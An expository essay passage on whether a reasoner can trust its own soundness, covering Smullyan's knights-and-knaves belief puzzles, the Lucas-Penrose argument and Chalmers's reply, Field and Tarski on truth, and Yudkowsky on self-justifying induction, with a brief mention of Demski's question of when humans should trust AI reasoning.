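Demski has since made questions of ideal decision theory a lower priority. In *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he describes a model meant to be closer to what happens in AI companies. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents the progress of AI, and he asks when the first should come to trust the second. The self-trust theorem covers only an inductor's relation to its own later opinions, so an answer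 requires new results. In another description of his research for MATS, Demski writes that there are "still fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

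## Can a person justifiably believe that their own reasoning is sound?

The logician Raymond Smullyan carried the theorems of Gödel and Löb over from provability to belief in *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of logic puzzles. His idealised reasoner meets four conditions:

1. It believes every tautology, and whenever it believes p and "if p, then q", it also believes q.
2. It believes that its beliefs are closed in this way.
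3. If it believes p, it believes that it believes p. Smullyan calls such a reasoner normal.
4. It believes that it is normal.

If □ means "the reasoner believes", the last three conditions correspond to the three derivability conditions. To get a contradiction, Smullyan also needs a sentence equivalent to "the reasoner never believes this sentence". He uses a story to get one, whereas in arithmetic it comes from the diagonal lemma.

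### A visit to the island of knights and knaves

Every native of an island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. The reasoner visits the island and believes these rules. A native tells it, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the statement that the native is a knight. By the rules, k is true exactly when the reasoner never believes k.

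Suppose the reasoner also believes that it is consistent. It can then argue as follows:

1. If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will believe what he said, which is that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. I will also believe that I do believe it, because I am normal. My beliefs will then be inconsistent.
3. I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
4. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.

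The reasoner now believes k and, by normality, believes that it believes k. It therefore concludes that the native's statement was false and that he is a knave. This makes its beliefs inconsistent, and the only questionable step was the appeal to its own consistency in line 3.

Reasoners with less self-awareness also get into trouble on the island, though not always into outright inconsistency:

| Conditions the reasoner meets | What it believes about itself | What happens |
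|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything it believes is true | It believes k and also believes that it does not believe k |
| 1 to 3 | It never believes something while believing that it doesn't | It becomes inconsistent |
| 1 to 4 | It is consistent | It becomes inconsistent |

In each case the problem comes from what the reasoner believes about itself. Smullyan warns against assuming that an accurate reasoner knows it is accurate. If we know that a reasoner has only true beliefs, we can work out whether the native is a knight, but a reasoner that doesn't know this about itself can't make the same inference.

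Believing a warning can make it true. Suppose a reasoner that meets conditions 1 and 3 believes that it would become inconsistent if it believed in its own consistency. If it then does believe that it is consistent, it will believe that it believes this, and will conclude from the warning that it is inconsistent. It now believes both that it is consistent and that it is inconsistent, so the warning was correct.

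### Beliefs that make themselves true

Smullyan's version of Löb's theorem concerns a patient who meets all four conditions. A doctor tells the patient that a cure on the island will work if they believe it will. The patient trusts the doctor but has no reason to expect to believe that the cure will work. Then a native says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

The patient reasons that if they come to believe the native is a knight, they will believe his statement, and will also believe that they believe he is a knight. They will therefore believe that the cure will work, and by the doctor's rule it will. So if the patient believes the native is a knight, the cure will work. This is what the native said, so he is a knight. The patient now believes he is a knight, and concludes that the cure will work.

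That is a good outcome if the doctor was right. But the same argument gives absurd results for beliefs that do not make themselves true. Someone sitting in their living room may be sure that if they believed there was an elephant in the room, there would be one. If they satisfied Smullyan's conditions and met the right native, they would conclude that there is one.

Their mistake was to state their confidence too broadly. They were relying on the fact that they would believe in the elephant only if they saw it, so they should have accepted only "if I believed it because I saw it, there would be an elephant". Löb's argument does not apply to this weaker claim, because the belief it produces comes from a logical puzzle rather than from seeing anything.

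### Which of these assumptions do people meet?

Nobody believes every tautology, since there are infinitely many. Smullyan remarks that condition 1 implies something like immortality. People also hold many beliefs without noticing that they hold them. But these limitations do little to keep the island argument from applying to real people, because it is only a few lines long and a person who understands it can draw all the necessary inferences.

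A better defence, which Smullyan recommends, is to refuse to believe the rules of the island. He points out that a formal system with enough arithmetic cannot do this, because it proves the troublesome equivalence. Even without the island's rules, we can write the sentence "I will never believe this sentence" in ordinary language. A person can still deny that it makes a definite claim, but they need a reason that doesn't also rule out ordinary statements about their beliefs.

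Smullyan's definition of consistency also differs from the ordinary one, because it covers everything the reasoner believes, has believed or will believe. Anyone who has ever rejected an earlier belief is inconsistent in this sense, so a sensible person would not claim to be consistent by this definition. They might instead claim that their present beliefs don't contradict one another. If the island argument then led them to a contradiction, they could withdraw that claim or stop believing the rules.

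### Do we know that we are sound?

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows that the human mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that if Lucas is right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human being. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

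Suppose that a formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements I can establish. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound and therefore consistent. Gödel's sentence for F is then true, and F does not prove it. But I have just established that sentence, so F does not prove everything I can establish.

*Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) discusses in detail the theorem behind this, that a sound system is incomplete. From the theorem I learn only that *if* F is sound, its Gödel sentence is true. To conclude that the sentence is true, I must know that F is sound. I could try to find out by inspecting F, but a system that captured everything a human mathematician can do might be far too complicated for that. Or I could rely on knowing both that I am F and that I am sound. Someone who thinks human minds are machines can deny that anyone knows both. Carlson's machine,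 for example, knows that it is truthful but not which program it is.

Mathematicians also make mistakes. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, gives the example of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ). Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his claim concerns only what they hold to be "unassailably" true.

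This defence depends on what "unassailable" means. If it means that a belief has passed the usual checks, then Kempe's false proof was unassailable for eleven years. If it means that nobody will ever find an error, then perhaps all our unassailable beliefs are true, but we can't tell which of our beliefs are unassailable.

### Chalmers's reply to Penrose

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds a second argument in Penrose's book and considers it more interesting. It does not require me to know which system I am:

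1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that I am sound, so on this supposition F is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound too.
3. Gödel's sentence for F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence by my own reasoning from the supposition that I am F. F′ consists of exactly that reasoning and that supposition, so F′ does prove it.

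This is a contradiction, and Penrose concludes that I am not F. Since F could be any formal system, he concludes that I am not a machine.

Chalmers locates the error in a different premise, the claim in step 2 that I know I am sound. He argues that this claim leads to a contradiction even if I am not a machine. We can add a symbol B for "I believe" to the language of arithmetic without assuming that any program lists my beliefs. The diagonal lemma still applies to formulas containing B, and gives a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". If I know that I am sound, I know that I do not believe 0 = 1. My beliefs are then inconsistent by the argument from Smullyan's island, provided that I draw simple inferences and know that I do.

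A mind that is not a machine would face the same contradiction, so the contradiction is no evidence that we are not machines. Chalmers concludes that we cannot know that we are sound, although we may be.

In his 1996 reply, Penrose restricted the beliefs in question to simple universal claims about numbers (Π1 sentences). If no program lists my beliefs, a statement about what I believe need not be a Π1 sentence. The sentence from the diagonal lemma then falls outside the restriction, so Chalmers's argument no longer works.

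However, Penrose's second argument also needs beliefs outside the restriction. Gödel's sentence for F′ is a Π1 sentence, but Penrose derives it from the supposition that he is F. He therefore has to trust conclusions of the form "if I am F, then π", where π is a Π1 sentence, and these conclusions mention his own reasoning. A machine that was F and trusted itself to this extent could go through the same four steps and wrongly conclude that it is not F. It might be just as convinced of its own soundness as Penrose is of his.

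Chalmers also notes that a system could know its own consistency through outside resources without contradiction. Suppose F covers only what a person can prove, and an expert they have good reason to trust tells them that F is consistent. They then know something that F does not prove. But if they use it as a premise in proofs, they are reasoning in F plus Con(F), and the expert has not vouched for that larger system.

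### Why can't we prove our whole theory sound?

The ordinary argument that PA is sound is that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. This argument needs a truth predicate that PA lacks. We have the word "true", and we seem free to apply it to everything we accept. In *Truth and the Unprovability of Consistency* (2006), the philosopher Hartry Field asks why we can't use the same argument to prove our whole theory sound, and therefore consistent.

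If our theory is consistent and has a computable list of axioms, the second incompleteness theorem implies that some step of this argument is not available within the theory. The theorem does not identify the step, which depends on our theory of truth, as Field explains.

Field himself wants a single truth predicate for the whole language, and he wants "φ is true" to be interchangeable with φ. To avoid the liar paradox, he does not accept "φ or not φ" for sentences like the liar. His theory allows us to infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ. The trouble comes when we try to state in general that this rule preserves truth, which the proof by induction requires. We would need to accept that if φ and φ → ψ are both true, then ψ is true. Because truth is interchangeable with assertion, this amounts to

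(φ ∧ (φ → ψ)) → ψ.

In classical logic this is a tautology, but with Field's truth predicate it leads to a contradiction. Take a Curry sentence κ, which is interchangeable with "if κ is true, then 0 = 1", and hence with κ → 0 = 1. Then:

1. Let φ be κ and ψ be 0 = 1. The formula becomes (κ ∧ (κ → 0 = 1)) → 0 = 1.
2. Since κ → 0 = 1 is interchangeable with κ, this reduces to κ → 0 = 1.
3. But κ → 0 = 1 is interchangeable with κ, so κ follows.
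4. From κ and κ → 0 = 1, the rule gives 0 = 1.

Field therefore uses the rule without accepting that it always preserves truth. He can accept each axiom as true and infer whatever the rules allow, without being able to prove that everything he could infer is true. On his view, an inference can be valid even if we cannot accept that it always preserves truth.

A rival answer, which goes back to Tarski, keeps classical logic but replaces the single truth predicate with a series of predicates, each of which applies only to sentences built with the earlier ones. We can use a new predicate to prove that the part of our theory without it is sound. The new predicate does not apply to sentences that contain it, so the proof never covers everything we accept. We can always extend the theory, but we cannot express the claim that our whole theory is true at any stage.

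Field's answer lets us meaningfully think "everything I accept is true", but it requires a weaker logic and a less familiar account of validity. Tarski's answer allows classical logic, but Lucas and Penrose then can't even express the general knowledge of their own soundness that they claim to have. Neither answer gives us a reason to think our reasoning is unsound. In both, the proof fails because of restrictions we need in order to avoid paradoxes about truth.

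### Three calculators

In the 2008 post that named PA+1 and Self-PA, Yudkowsky drew a lesson for human thinking. He compared the formal systems with three pocket calculators on which someone presses "2 + 3":

- One calculator works out 2 + 3 and displays 5. It corresponds to PA.
- Another works out what the first calculator displays, perhaps by tracing its circuits, and also displays 5. It corresponds to PA+1.
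- The third works out what it itself displays when someone presses "2 + 3". It could display 54 and be right, because that is indeed what it displays. It corresponds to Self-PA.

The calculator comparison explains well why trusting a fixed method differs from trusting oneself. A calculator that reports on another calculator still depends on how addition works, while one that reports on itself does not. The comparison fits Self-PA less well. The self-reporting calculator could just as well display 5, and whatever it displays is true, whereas Self-PA proves every sentence, including the false ones. That calculator is more like Henkin's sentence before Löb's theorem, when it seemed coherent to call the sentence either provable or unprovable.

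Yudkowsky advises trusting a thought because it follows specific trustworthy rules, not just because one thinks it. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* correctly says that Löb's theorem supports this "by analogy". It is good advice for the person in the living room, whose confidence about elephants rested on trust in their eyesight. It also fits how people check a long multiplication. They trust the answer because each step follows a method they have reason to trust.

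The advice doesn't explain how to decide which rules are trustworthy, which takes further reasoning with its own rules. Yudkowsky admits that people are too reflective to stop there, and that they can ask why they should trust even a supposedly ultimate framework. His own answers seemed circular to him. He used induction to conclude that induction often works, and he used Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the facts, to justify Occam's razor. He had not been able to show that this was inconsistent, and he suspected that it was valid.

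### Can induction support itself?

Induction here means expecting the future to resemble the past, not mathematical induction. Six weeks earlier, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky had discussed how we might justify that expectation. He begins by showing that evidence alone does not settle what to expect.

Suppose we draw three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If we initially thought that each ball had the same unknown chance of being red, with every value equally likely, the next ball has a 4/11 chance of being red. If we knew instead that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11. The same draws make red less likely than white on the first assumption and more likely on the second.

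We can imagine creatures who expect the future to be unlike the past. Their method of prediction has always failed, and by their standards this is an excellent reason to expect it to work next time. Their method supports itself in the same way that induction does, so self-support does not show that a method is reliable.

Yudkowsky accepts that he cannot justify induction to someone who starts with no way of reasoning at all, since "there is no argument that you can explain to a rock". He instead examines his methods as critically as he can, using the best methods he has. In *My Kind of Reflection*, he applies this approach to Occam's razor and concludes that the simplest explanation of the razor's success is that the universe is fundamentally simple.

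He distinguishes this from ordinary circular reasoning with the example of a sheet of paper that contains the sentences "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams." The first sentence supports the second, but it would support any other number equally well, because nothing connects the writing on the sheet to the mass of helium.

A justification of induction, by contrast, includes an account of how our methods came to work. Natural selection would have eliminated animals that expected the opposite of what experience taught them. Yudkowsky raises the objection that most randomly generated minds could come to approve of their own methods and still be wrong. He answers that evolution did not generate our minds at random. This history gives us more reason to trust our methods than our approval of them does.

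The account of evolution depends on induction, so it won't persuade a creature that reasons the other way. But it does show how induction differs from the sheet of paper. The sheet's endorsement of itself stays the same whatever the world is like, while the case for induction depends on what has happened. If predictions based on the past began to fail regularly, we would have inductive grounds to trust induction less. The case for the creatures' method also depends on its record, since a long run of successes would lead them to expect it to fail. So this difference doesn't refute them. We can only say that their method has a terrible record, judged by the methods we have.

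This justification is weak, but the justification for logic itself is similar. To show that the rule for inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ is reliable, we have to use that rule or one like it. A person who already reasons this way can learn from the argument how the rule works and where it might go wrong, but someone who rejected the rule could not follow the argument.

### What the theorems imply about human belief

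A human being has no fixed list of axioms. We learn new facts, acquire new concepts and forget things, and nobody could write a program that lists everything a particular person will ever conclude. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem therefore does not apply directly to a person, as it does to PA. But this doesn't refute the arguments by Smullyan and Chalmers, which don't require such a program. They assume only a reasoner who makes a few simple inferences, knows that they make them, and accepts with certainty both the self-referential equivalence and their own consistency.

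People differ most from these idealised reasoners in how certain they are. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, an essay on how an AI could trust its own deductions, describes human self-trust as the belief that "things I believe are probably true". The word "probably" matters because a person can be right to rely on each of their beliefs while denying that all of them are true. If someone has a thousand independent beliefs and is 99% sure of each, they should expect about ten to be false, and the probability that all are true is about 0.004%.

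So a careful person has reason to reject the claim "everything I believe is true" even without Löb's theorem. But they can have good evidence that most of their beliefs are true, or that their beliefs on a certain subject are usually true. They can check their memories against a diary or their sums against a calculator, and find out how often they were right. They may discover that they are reliable about dates but unreliable about how long a task will take.

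Such checks also use the person's own reasoning, so they could miss an error that affected all of the person's methods. But they still catch many errors, because people's abilities are partly independent. Someone with poor eyesight can still notice that they keep bumping into things, and a friend may notice a mistake that they have missed.

People can also respond to a contradiction by giving up a belief, which Self-L cannot do because its soundness axioms are permanent. If a person's assumption that they are always right leads to an absurd conclusion, they can drop it and keep their other beliefs, including the belief that they are usually right.

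The theorems imply that a person who can follow the arguments cannot consistently hold that reaching a conclusion always guarantees its truth, even when the conclusion depends on this guarantee. That person can still be justified in relying on a conclusion because of the evidence for it and the track record of the method that produced it.
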